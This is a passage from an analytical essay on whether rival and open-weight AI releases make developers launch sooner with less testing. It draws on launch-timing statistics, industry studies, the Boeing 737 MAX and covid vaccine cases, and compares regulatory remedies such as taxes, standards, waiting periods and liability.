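If four companies each launch once every 90 days, the formula gives about 0.008 seven-day clusters a year, or one every 130 years. If each launches once every 45 days, it gives 0.12 a year, because halving the interval multiplies the result by 2⁴, or 16. The formula gives slightly too high a result when launches are frequent, since a company may launch twice in the same window. The table uses the exact chance that a company launches at least once in *w* days, which is 1 − e^(−*rw*).

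| Each company launches every | Expected clusters a year, all four within 7 days | Expected clusters a year, all four within 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 45 days | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 30 days | 0.44 | 1.7 |

The right row depends on what counts as a launch. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a version of GPT-5.1 for programmers, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November. If only flagship models count, using the 12 November date stretches the cluster to 12 days, and the expected number of clusters is 0.03 a year, assuming each company launches a flagship about every three months. If specialised versions count, the seven-day window stands, but all the other specialised versions count too. Launches are then much more frequent, and the expected number is between 0.10 and 0.44 a year. Combining the seven-day window with the lower launch rate would wrongly make the cluster look like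 a once-in-a-century event.

People would also have noticed a cluster in any other year, so one year is too short a period for calculating the chance of one. Over three years, the chance of at least one such cluster is about 9% on the flagship count and 25% on the count with a launch every 45 days. Adding Meta as a fifth company multiplies the expected number of clusters by five, because there are five ways to pick four companies from five. With eight companies, enough to include the leading Chinese developers, there are 70 ways.

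November 2025 was therefore somewhat unusual if we count only flagships from the four companies Qi names, and ordinary if we count more broadly. The close dates may not have been a coincidence, but the companies need not have been reacting to each other's launches. American companies like to announce products before Thanksgiving, which fell on 27 November that year, and companies that buy the same new chips at about the same time may finish training at about the same time. Fear of coming last could also bunch launches together, as it does in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model.

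The same arithmetic makes the more striking cluster of July 2026 less surprising. codingwithroby counted five frontier models that shipped or came back online between 1 and 16 July. The dates of two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, depended on the government. The other three, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, a new model from Meta and Kimi K3, all came out between 6 and 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes SpaceXAI and Meta as trying aggressively to catch up with the leaders, which would make them launch often. If three companies each launch every 45 days, all three will launch within ten days of each other about once a year by chance.

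### Proving that one launch caused another

Even if releases cluster more than chance can explain, that wouldn't show which launch caused which. Looking only at launches whose dates were announced before the rival's release can help narrow this down. OpenAI kept its date for o3-mini after R1, but missed the date for its own open model after K2. Google was already late with Gemini 3.5 Pro and remained late after K3. None of the three launched early. By contrast, The Verge reported that OpenAI moved up GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3, though OpenAI had not made the original date public.

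Three cases are a small and biased sample. Companies announce dates when they're confident of the product, and they gain little by launching before a date they have promised. Most launches have no public date, so companies may have moved some of them up without anyone outside noticing.

Executives' statements also can't show whether a rival's release sped up a launch, because a company would probably have said the same thing either way. Altman had an interest in sounding fast after R1. Anthropic had an interest in attributing Fable 5's date to its safeguards, because admitting that a competitor had hurried the release would have embarrassed a company known for caution. Either statement may still be true.

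A closer check would copy Krieger's study of drug companies, which compared how firms responded to failures in the same technology and in different ones. For AI, the check would compare rivals' launches after strong open releases with their launches after weak ones. Weak releases happen in the same season, with the same chip supply and general mood, but give rivals little reason to react. If rivals launched sooner only after strong releases, a common cause would be a much less likely explanation. It would also help to find the effect concentrated in cheap models, as Google's Flash launches suggest it might be.

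Such a study could detect only large effects. A company that launches every 45 days on average has a 27% chance of launching in any given fortnight. If a rival's release doubled the company's launch rate for two weeks, that chance would rise to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to observe about 43 fortnights that follow a rival's release, or 11 releases with four rivals each. If the release raised the launch rate by only a fifth, the chance of a launch would rise to 31%, and the researcher would need about 800 fortnights, or 200 releases. Developers publish perhaps half a dozen strong open models a year, so observing 200 releases would take more than thirty years.

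## Measured races in other industries

Other industries offer far more data than AI, with thousands of comparable races among hospitals, cinemas and laboratories. Economists have estimated how much rivalry changed the timing of these races. Most of the studies measure what firms do when they expect a rival to move, but a few measure what firms do after a rival has moved, which is closer to the question about open weights.

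### Hospitals and their neighbours' patients

A hospital that buys a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner attracts patients, some of whom would otherwise have gone to a nearby hospital. This gives it two reasons to buy early, and Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, estimated how much each mattered in the United States.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a scanner would bring a hospital an extra $500,000 a year, $300,000 of it from its neighbour's patients, and that waiting a year would make the scanner $400,000 cheaper. The hospital would buy now. A company that owned both hospitals would wait, because it would count only the $200,000 of new business. Economists call the motive to buy early to win a neighbour's patients business stealing, and it applies even if the neighbour never reacts.

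The second motive is preemption. Suppose that waiting would save $600,000. A hospital whose neighbour had no plans to buy would wait. But if the neighbour will buy this year unless the hospital buys first, waiting also costs the hospital $300,000 in patients lost to the neighbour. Buying first is then worth $800,000, which is more than waiting would save, so the hospital buys.

Schmidt-Dengler estimated the profits and costs in a game where hospitals choose when to buy scanners, using differences between local markets in demand, number of hospitals and purchase dates. He then ran experiments on the estimated game to separate the effects of business stealing and preemption. Competition changed adoption dates and profits substantially, mostly through business stealing. Preemption had a significant effect but accounted for a small share of the change.

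Qi's worked example showed the opposite, since fear of being overtaken was the only thing that moved the first launch from 2.40 to 0.38. If AI developers behave more like hospitals, they hurry mainly to win customers, and would hurry nearly as much if their rivals' launch dates were fixed. An open release would then affect them mostly by changing how many customers are left to win, and less by revealing a rival's progress. The comparison is loose, since a hospital keeps a scanner for years, while an AI developer that falls behind in July can be ahead again in September.

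Surgical robots give a more direct measure of business stealing. Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, studied prostate cancer treatment, where robotic surgery became the dominant intensive method within six years. Hospitals that bought a robot gained prostate cancer patients. The total number of patients in the local market rose by less, so some of these patients came from rival hospitals.

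Rivalry can also do damage without changing launch dates. *Induced Physician-Induced Demand* (Ikegami, Onishi and Wakamori, 2020) found that when nearby public hospitals bought MRI scanners, Japanese hospitals lost patients and their doctors took more scans of each remaining patient to make up for it. An AI developer that loses customers to a free model could likewise keep its launch date but loosen the safeguards that annoy its paying users, which a study of launch dates would miss.

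### Competing with one's own product

An established company has a reason to wait that a newcomer lacks, because its new product would take sales from its old one. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied this effect, called cannibalisation, among makers of hard disk drives as the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 to compare the effects of cannibalisation, preemption and differences in the cost of innovating.

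The established makers had strong reasons to move before the newcomers and could innovate more cheaply, but they still moved later. Cannibalisation explains at least 51% of the difference in timing, according to Igami's 2013 draft. So the threat of a rival did push these firms to move sooner, but cannibalisation delayed them more.

An open release may weaken that opposing effect. Suppose a developer's old model earns $60 million a month, and a new one would earn $100 million but end sales of the old one. Each month of delay then costs $40 million. If somebody publishes a free model about as good as the old one, the old model's earnings might drop to $20 million and the new one's expected earnings to $90 million. A month's delay would then cost $70 million, so the developer would have more reason to hurry. If the free model were nearly as good as the new one, the new one might earn only $30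 million, and a month's delay would cost $10 million.

The effect therefore depends on which of the developer's products the open model competes with. In December 2026 the best open model scored about as high as Claude Fable 5.1 but well below Fable 5.2, so it competed mainly with the leader's previous product. An open release speeds the leader up in that case.

Cannibalisation is probably weaker in AI than it was in disk drives, because subscribers usually pay the same fee for whichever model is current. Google in 2022 may be an exception, because a good chatbot threatened its search business. Holding LaMDA back protected that business only until ChatGPT came out, after which Google would have lost some searches whether or not it released its own chatbot.

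### Early drive-ins

A business that opens early and faces no rival may have deterred competitors, or there may never have been any. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between these explanations for American drive-in cinemas, which spread across the country between 1945 and 1957.

Their method relies on the size of the market. Suppose a drive-in costs $100,000 to build this year and $80,000 next year, and two owners are considering the same county. The table gives invented profits in thousands of dollars.

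| County | Profit this year, alone | All later profit, alone | All later profit, each of two | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 48 | 25 | Nobody builds |
| Medium | 8 | 96 | 50 | One owner builds this year |
| Large | 16 | 192 | 100 | Both build next year |

In the medium county, an owner with no rival would wait a year and make $16,000. With a rival, waiting is risky because the rival might build first, or both might build next year and lose $30,000 each. An owner who builds now makes only $4,000 but keeps the rival out, because a second cinema would never earn back its cost. In the large county, a second cinema would earn back its cost whatever the first owner does, so building early keeps nobody out and earns $16,000 instead of $20,000.

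Preemption should therefore make early openings most common in medium-sized markets. To test this, Gil and colleagues needed a measure of market size that didn't also affect building costs, so they used the number of warm days in each county, with highs between 25 and 35 °C. Drive-ins closed when it was cold, so counties with more warm days offered more nights of business.

Among the 1,996 counties that got at least one drive-in, an opening before 1950 became more likely as the share of warm days rose to about 47%, and less likely above that. The drop in the warmest fifth of counties is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.045). Owners there had not lost interest, since by 1957 the warmest counties had at least as many drive-ins as the next warmest. The evidence is weaker when Gil and colleagues measure the years until the first opening, because the same test gives p = 0.069 and an older test finds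 no significant pattern.

The paper also estimates a full model of the industry to work out what would have happened if owners could have committed to opening dates in advance. The published version finds that preemption raised the number of early openings by up to 40%, compared with 50% in the 2024 draft. At 40%, two out of every seven early drive-ins opened early because of preemption. Preemption had no effect on how many drive-ins a county ended up with.

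In medium-sized markets, preemption raised drive-in owners' building costs by only about 5% and lowered their firms' expected value by only about 1%. In Qi's example, racing costs each firm two-fifths of what it would earn from a late joint launch. The comparisons aren't identical, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that drive-in owners in the estimated model don't know each other's costs, so they can't undercut each other day by day as Qi's firms do.

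The 1% also covers only the owners' losses. A drive-in that opened too soon had paid too much for its equipment, but its customers were no worse off. When an AI developer launches too soon, much of the harm may fall on other people, so a race that barely reduces the firms' profits could still do a lot of damage.

Much of the drive-in motive of keeping rivals out by entering first disappears in AI, because launching a general-purpose model first does not keep out Google or Moonshot. The AI market resembles the large county. Preemption seems more plausible for a specialised product, such as a model for one branch of law, where a good first entrant could leave too little business for a second. Publishing the weights would deter rivals even more, since they would have to compete with a free product.

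### What the second team gets

The first-mover share has been an assumption so far, but researchers have measured it directly for one kind of race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that usually keeps a structure private until its discoverers publish. Two teams can therefore finish the same protein without knowing about each other. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's records to find such races and see what happened to the losers.

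Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 research races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's research magazine. The second team's paper was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 24% less likely to become a hit, and it received 21% fewer citations. But most losing teams still published. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein estimate that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing by only 2.6%, and conclude that these races are "not winner-take-all".

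If the first paper gets 100 citations and the second gets 79, the first has 56% of the total, far below the 70% that Qi assumes. In Choi and colleagues' game, with the numbers used earlier, a rival's launch can make a firm rush only if the first launcher's share is above about 64%, so at 56% both firms finish their tests.

In Qi's game, giving the first mover the same 56% share still brings the first launch forward from time 2.40 to 0.98 and lowers the launched model's quality from 0.91 to 0.62. The two games differ because Qi's firms can win the larger share by launching a moment earlier, giving up almost nothing, while launching early in the other game means selling an untested product for a whole period. A modest first-mover advantage is therefore dangerous mainly where a firm can gain it by cutting a few days at a time. Most decisions to shorten an AI model's testing probably involve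 such small cuts.

Developers also act on the share they expect the first launcher to get, and that estimate may be wrong. Kellogg Insight reports that scientists' fears of being scooped are exaggerated. If an AI developer believed that the second firm would get only half as much as the first, it would put the first launcher's share at 67%. At that share, a rival's launch would make it rush, even if the true share were 56%.

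It is hard to judge how well the figure applies to AI. A second structure of the same protein adds little to the first, whereas a second AI model may be cheaper or better, so coming second could hurt less in AI. But it could also hurt more, because customers may have to cancel a subscription to switch models, while scientists can easily cite a different paper. The study also covers teams that had both finished their work when the first one published. A team still a year from finishing might lose much more, or give up, but a near tie is the right comparison for AI launches a few weeks apart.

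### Finished sooner and less well

Researchers can also use the same archive to measure how racing affects quality. Teams collect their data at synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays, and report when they take a sample there. Researchers can therefore see who was working on which protein, as Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Each structure in the archive also has standard quality scores, such as its level of detail and how well the model fits the data.

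Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that proteins with more scientific promise attracted more competing teams, and that those teams finished their work faster but did it less well. Both patterns were weaker among scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. This suggests that the difficulty of promising proteins does not alone explain the lower quality, since it should have affected these scientists' work just as much.

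Scientists trade off a better result against the risk of being beaten to it. Unlike in the undercutting race, a scientist usually can't see how close a rival is. Qi's quality curve can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a rival may publish at any moment, at a steady average rate, and a team that is beaten publishes at once and loses a fixed fraction of its reward. The team should stop improving its work when the growth rate of quality falls below the discount rate plus the product of the rate of being beaten and the fraction lost. The dates and qualities below assume a discount rate of 0.1.

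| A rival publishes on average | If being second costs 21% | If being second costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Date 2.40, quality 0.91 | Date 2.40, quality 0.91 |
| Once every 2 units of time | Date 1.77, quality 0.83 | Date 1.35, quality 0.74 |
| Once every unit of time | Date 1.44, quality 0.76 | Date 0.98, quality 0.63 |

At a loss of 21%, a team that can't see its rivals publishes at 1.44, even when a rival is likely to turn up soon. Firms that can watch and undercut each other launch at 0.98 for the same prize. Hidden competition still lowers quality, but less than visible competition does, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of secret progress. The table also shows that a team that overestimates the loss as 50% finishes at 0.98 when it should have taken until 1.44.

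Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures added to the archive since its founding in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Other scientists bear much of this cost, because they either rely on the poor structures or redo them. In that respect, structural biology resembles AI more closely than the drive-ins do.

Researchers rushed most on the most promising proteins. If the same holds in AI, developers will rush most with their most capable models, whose flaws could do the most damage. Customers have little way to punish haste because they can't look up how thoroughly a developer tested a model, whereas anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure on the day it appears, and journals can reject a bad one. Other scientists can also replace a poor structure with a better one, but a flawed open-weight model stays in circulation after its developer has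 improved on it.

### After a rival has moved

These results are all about threats. A study of surgical robots in American hospitals by Shirish Sundaresan, Andrew Boysen and Atul Nerkar comes closer to an actual release, because it follows what hospitals did after a competitor bought a robot. Hospitals with harder cases tended to put off buying one and could invest in something else instead, while those with easier cases were likely to buy one sooner, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Focus on customers not competitors when responding to first movers*.

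In an average over all these hospitals, two real effects in opposite directions could have nearly cancelled out. The same could happen with AI. After Kimi K3 came out, Google sped up its small models but not its largest one, though it had other reasons for both. A researcher studying the effect of open releases should therefore separate models for routine work from models for difficult work before averaging. The hospital evidence is less useful on safety, because the hospitals were buying a finished machine from a manufacturer and had no tests of their own to cut short.

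A launch can also bring news of a rival's failure. In Krieger's study, drug companies were more than twice as likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned a very similar one. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in how often firms dropped projects after such news with the change among projects that had no such news. This helps rule out the explanation that the whole field was doing badly at the time.

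Krieger's result roughly indicates the correlation between rivals' risks, a parameter in Choi and colleagues' game for which there is little evidence from AI. In the worked case, each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If a rival's failure doubles that chance to 40%, the correlation is 0.25, half the value assumed earlier. This lower correlation barely changes the range of first-mover shares in which a firm copies its rival, from 64–78% to about 65–79%.

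The weaker correlation matters more for a firm that might wait and watch its rival's launch. At a correlation of 0.5, a firm whose test catches three in four unsafe models stays out of the market if its own model passes but the rival's fails. At 0.25, the same firm puts the chance that its model is unsafe at 14%, below the 17% limit, and launches anyway. It therefore gains little by letting the rival go first. The firm would stay out if the rival's failure multiplied the risk by about 2.2 instead of 2.

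Krieger's "more than twice" is too close to that limit to settle the question. It also measures how often firms gave up, which may not change in proportion to their estimate of the risk. The figure applies only to launches that visibly go wrong. A popular open model with no known accidents is good news about similar models, so a rival that is still testing has one less reason to keep testing.

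## Aircraft and vaccines: two rivals' early moves

The statistical studies average over thousands of decisions, so they rarely show who made a decision or why. Two well-documented cases do, and in both a mistake could kill people. In 2010 Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, and Boeing responded with a model that crashed twice. In 2020 Russia approved a covid-19 vaccine before testing it on large numbers of people, but Western vaccine developers continued their own large trials.

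### Boeing changes its plan

Airbus launched the A320neo on 1 December 2010. It was an existing airliner with new engines and wing tips, and Airbus (2010) promised fuel savings of up to 15% and deliveries from spring 2016. Boeing's competing 737 was a 1960s design. Boeing planned to replace it with an all-new aircraft from 2019, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing to re-engine 737, pushes new narrowbody back* (2011).

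At first Boeing kept to that plan. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of its airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 because the business case was hard to make. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an inquiry by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes that call as the turning point.

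On 20 July American announced orders for 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. As part of the deal, it committed to 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing's board had not yet approved (Boeing 2011). Boeing formally launched the re-engined aircraft, which became the 737 MAX, on 30 August with commitments for 496 from five airlines.

Boeing changed its plan only when a large customer was about to leave, months after its rival launched a product, and then it moved within weeks. Kimi K3 could likewise take few customers from other AI developers until anyone could host it.

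Boeing's executives gave other reasons for the switch. Albaugh said that the technology for a new aircraft existed but that the "production system is not understood", FlightGlobal reported. He also said that customers wanted certainty about delivery dates. An outside analyst put the cost of an all-new aircraft at about $10 billion, against $3 billion for new engines. These reasons are plausible, but they don't rule out competition as a cause. If Boeing had been the only supplier, airlines that could not get enough new aircraft from it would have had to wait, but in 2011 they could go to Airbus.

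### Five years of saving time and money

The MAX's larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to tip upwards in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it force the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

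The House committee found signs of haste throughout the programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing the aircraft's electronics. The following year, managers rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have forced airlines to retrain pilots in simulators.

Retraining mattered because of a contract Boeing had signed with Southwest Airlines in December 2011. Boeing would owe Southwest at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

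In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change gave Boeing permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual.

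The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensors set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

### Was haste to blame?

The committee's Democratic staff listed pressure to compete with the A320neo first among their report's five themes. They also wrote that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure", and much of their evidence suggests that bad design and weak oversight mattered more than timing.

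Boeing had more than four years between the ten-second test and certification, enough time to connect MCAS to the second sensor or tell pilots that the software existed. It did neither, but after the crashes it planned to use both sensors.

Boeing had made similar mistakes on the 787 Dreamliner, an all-new aircraft that regulators grounded in 2013 after battery fires. Investigators found inadequate FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions by Boeing, as the committee later did with the MAX. An all-new replacement for the 737, built by the same company under the same regulator, might have had serious faults too. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, without comparable crashes.

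The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but that the process did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. An unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying MCAS. After the first crash, when the race to launch was already over, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, and it still let the MAX fly.

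Competition with Airbus explains well why Boeing modified the 737 and kept to a tight schedule, and it helps explain why Boeing promised airlines cheap training. It is a much weaker explanation for the single sensor or for what Boeing kept from the FAA.

### Russia registers first

Russia registered Sputnik V, a vaccine from Moscow's Gamaleya Institute, on 11 August 2020. Clinical trials had begun less than two months earlier (Akst, *Russia Approves World's First Coronavirus Vaccine*), and the Phase 3 trial had started only the week before (Kun.uz, *Putin says Russia registered first coronavirus vaccine in the world*, 2020). In a Phase 3 trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo to test whether it prevents disease and to look for uncommon side effects. Defenders of the decision, such as the head of Russia's Almazov Centre (2020), argued that the vaccine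 was safe because the Gamaleya Institute had built it on a proven method.

The registration was partly symbolic. The certificate gave 1 January 2021 as the date for civilian use, although the Health Ministry hoped to start mass vaccination in October. Russia registered its vaccine almost four months before Britain authorised the one Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech, but it began large-scale vaccination, in Moscow clinics, on 5 December, only three days before Britain started giving Pfizer's vaccine.

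### The pledge and the two-month rule

On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a Phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The full text is on Pfizer's website. The White House wanted an authorisation before the US election on 3 November, and Dyer, in *Covid-19*, describes the pledge as a promise to resist political pressure, though it looks like a reply to Russia because it came four weeks after Russia approved Sputnik V.

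The signatories gave up little by making the pledge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expected large trials. Only four of the nine companies had vaccines in late-stage trials, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*, and the other five may have benefited from a promise that held back the leaders. The signatories also did not say how long they would watch trial participants for side effects.

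On 6 October the FDA asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had to have been observed for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of its vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects generally begin within six weeks and that the second month might show whether protection was fading quickly. The FDA usually wants six months of safety data for a full licence, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of effectiveness data for its own emergency list.

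The FDA published the guidance despite reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Roll Call reported that President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job". The guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), was formally non-binding, but no company could distribute a vaccine in the United States without the agency's authorisation.

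Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data, so the rule delayed its application by at most 11 days. Even that delay did harm, because covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the FDA on 11 December.

The companies were still racing, and they developed vaccines in under a year by overlapping the testing stages and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They saved time on everything except the part of the trial that the FDA would check.

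### Why Boeing hurried and the vaccine makers kept testing

The FDA and the FAA could both refuse a product. But the FDA required the same length of follow-up from every vaccine maker, which money and effort could not shorten, and its own staff reviewed the data. The FAA relied partly on Boeing's employees for its review. It also treated the MAX as a modified 737, so Boeing could ask for exceptions to current requirements. One exception, granted on grounds of cost and practicality, let Boeing leave out a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The rules thus made modifying the 737 cheaper as well as faster.

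The two first movers also threatened their rivals differently. Airbus sold directly to Boeing's best customers, but no American or west European regulator had authorised Sputnik V, so it took no sales from Pfizer there. It also didn't disrupt Pfizer's trials. Volunteers who may have received a placebo have good reason to leave a trial if they can get a working vaccine elsewhere, and Krause and Gruber warned that losing placebo groups would make it harder to evaluate other vaccines. An early authorisation in the United States could therefore have damaged rivals' trials even if every company had wanted to finish them.

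The effect of liability is less obvious. In Choi and colleagues' game, a firm with lower liability is more likely to rush. US law shielded covid vaccine makers from almost all lawsuits, while the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020. Based on liability alone, we would expect the vaccine makers to rush and Boeing to hold back, but the opposite happened. Boeing would have gained by avoiding a $400 million training bill only if doing so raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about two percentage points. Its managers presumably believed the extra risk was far smaller, so the potential loss didn't deter them. The vaccine makers faced a more immediate loss, since healthy people could refuse a vaccine they didn't trust, and a scandal over one product might have put them off the others.

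Finally, Boeing had more to lose by coming second than the vaccine makers did. AIN's *American Pulls Trigger on Massive Narrowbody Order* (2011) reported that American's orders covered deliveries until 2022, and CAPA's *Airbus formally offers A320neo* (2010) reported that Airbus expected to find buyers for 4,000 A320neos over 15 years. An airline that has just bought a fleet from Airbus won't buy another from Boeing next year. By responding quickly, Boeing kept 43% of American's order. In the first months of vaccination, demand so far exceeded supply that every authorised producer could sell whatever it made.

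An open-weight AI release combines features of both cases. It reaches customers in most countries at once, so developers don't have the separate markets that protected Pfizer. Unlike airlines, customers can usually switch back within weeks. But American developers don't need a regulator's permission to launch, so a company that wants to finish its tests can't count on its rivals having to do the same.

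### Too few cases to rank the causes

The standard, the separate markets and the short-lived advantage all gave the vaccine makers reason to wait, and all three were weaker or absent in Boeing's case. Two cases are too few to tell which factor mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough. The 11 days between Pfizer's result and its application are better evidence that the rule mattered, because the company, product and market stayed the same.

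The cases are also famous for their outcomes. The public knows about Boeing's countdown clock and its simulator test because 346 people died and Congress obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Companies that hurry to answer a rival without causing serious harm rarely face such an inquiry. Sputnik V's Phase 3 trial later reported that the vaccine was about 92% effective, but that does not make its early registration a sound decision, because nobody knew in August whether it would work.

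Boeing could study the A320neo but could not copy it, and Pfizer gained nothing for its own vaccine from Russia's. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an open release makes developers launch sooner by giving them something to build on.

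## Rules on when a model may launch

A government that wants AI developers to finish their tests could set a minimum standard for all of them, as the FDA did for vaccine makers with its two-month rule. It could also tax harmful launches, impose a waiting period, make developers pay for accidents or approve releases in stages. Some of these measures would end a race between developers, while others would only slow it a little.

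### Why a tax leaves the race running

Qi compares several of these rules in the two-firm example, where the first firm to launch takes 70% of the market. The race brings the first launch forward to date 0.38. A firm with no competitor would launch at 2.40, and someone who counted the harm to the public as well as the value of the models would launch both at 2.64.

Suppose the government taxes each launch by the amount of harm it does, in proportion to the firm's share of the market. Unfinished models earn much less after tax, and a firm with no competitor would wait until about 2.54. But the first firm to launch still gets 70% of the market. If both plan to launch at 2.54, either can launch a day earlier, pay almost the same tax and take the larger share. So the firms undercut each other again until the first launch is at 0.78. Doubling the tax moves the first launch to about 0.97.

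A minimum standard works differently because it makes undercutting illegal. If no firm may launch until its model reaches the quality it would have at date 2.64, neither can launch earlier to beat the other. Neither wants to wait longer, because that date is already later than the one it would choose alone. Both launch on the first permitted day and split the market.

| Rule | First launch | Second launch | Quality of the first model | Social value if both launch on the first date | Social value with one leader and one follower |
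|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.32 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 2.54 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Standard set at the social optimum | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The fifth column has Qi's figures, which assume that both firms rush. The figures in the last column allow the second firm to wait, as it would want to. The ranking stays the same, and the tax still closes 54% of the gap between no rule and the best outcome. But the gap shrinks from 1.29 to 0.65 because one of the two models comes out in good condition even without a rule, so regulation is worth about half as much as in Qi's figures.

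The correction matters more for weak standards. Qi argues that any standard between the rushed quality and the best one is better than no rule, which is true if both firms would otherwise launch at 0.38. But if one firm would otherwise wait, a weak standard can make it launch sooner. A model reaches a standard of 0.5 at date 0.69. A firm earns 0.23 by launching that day alongside its rival, and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 for the smaller share. Both firms therefore launch half-finished models at 0.69, and the social value is zero, slightly worse than with no rule.

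A standard of 0.75 would raise the social value to 0.54. A standard of 0.99 is far too strict and would delay both launches to 4.6, but the social value would still be 0.62. In this example, a regulator who isn't sure where to set the standard should set it too high rather than too low.

All of this assumes that a better model is also safer. But a model that gets better at hacking becomes both more useful and more dangerous, so a real standard would have to measure the safeguards, which is hard to do, as the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed.

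### Waiting periods and frozen models

A waiting period is easier to write into law than a standard because officials only have to check dates to enforce it. Qi argues that a waiting period makes matters worse if the developer cannot change the model during it, just as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug during an FDA review. In the example, a wait of 0.19 leads the firms to submit their models at time 0.19 so that they can still launch at time 0.38. The public gets models of quality 0.17 instead of 0.32 on the same date, and social value drops to −1.14.

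This doesn't follow from the model. The wait postpones the income from launching first and the income from launching second by the same amount, so it lowers both by about 2%. The two are still equal at 0.38, and Qi's own appendix derives this equality condition before giving a different date. The firms would submit at 0.38 and launch at 0.57 with models as good as before, so the wait would delay the launch without making anyone safer.

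A frozen waiting period can increase harm when a firm is racing against a date that the rule doesn't move. In the earlier example, a firm launches just before date 2 with a model of quality 0.86, because launching after a free foreign model would leave it with 60% of the market instead of 70%. If it has to submit a frozen model 0.5 before launch, it can submit at 1.5 with a quality of 0.78 and earn 0.45, or keep working until 2.40, launch after the free model and earn 0.41. It therefore submits at 1.5, which raises the harm from its launch from 0.018 to 0.050.

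If the firm may keep improving its safeguards during the wait, it can submit at 1.5 and still launch at date 2 with a model of quality 0.86. The rule then neither harms nor helps. Qi expects an improvement, because a firm that submits at 0.38 and works for another 0.5 launches a model of quality 0.59, which raises social value from 0.06 to 0.46. But a firm that can submit an unfinished model will submit it sooner. The waiting period has to start with something that a developer can't easily bring forward, such as the end of the main training run. The wait then gives the developer time to work on safeguards that it would otherwise have skipped.

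Freezing a model during review is also a problem when progress is unpredictable, because the developer can't fix any flaws it finds. This matters most for open weights, since the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded after publication either.

### Setting liability at the right level

Making developers pay for accidents has the advantage that nobody has to judge a model before it launches. Choi and colleagues work out how much a firm should pay so that its choice matches society's. A safe model earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of *C* beyond what they pay. An unsafe model does harm *D*. The firm's liability should then be

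*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

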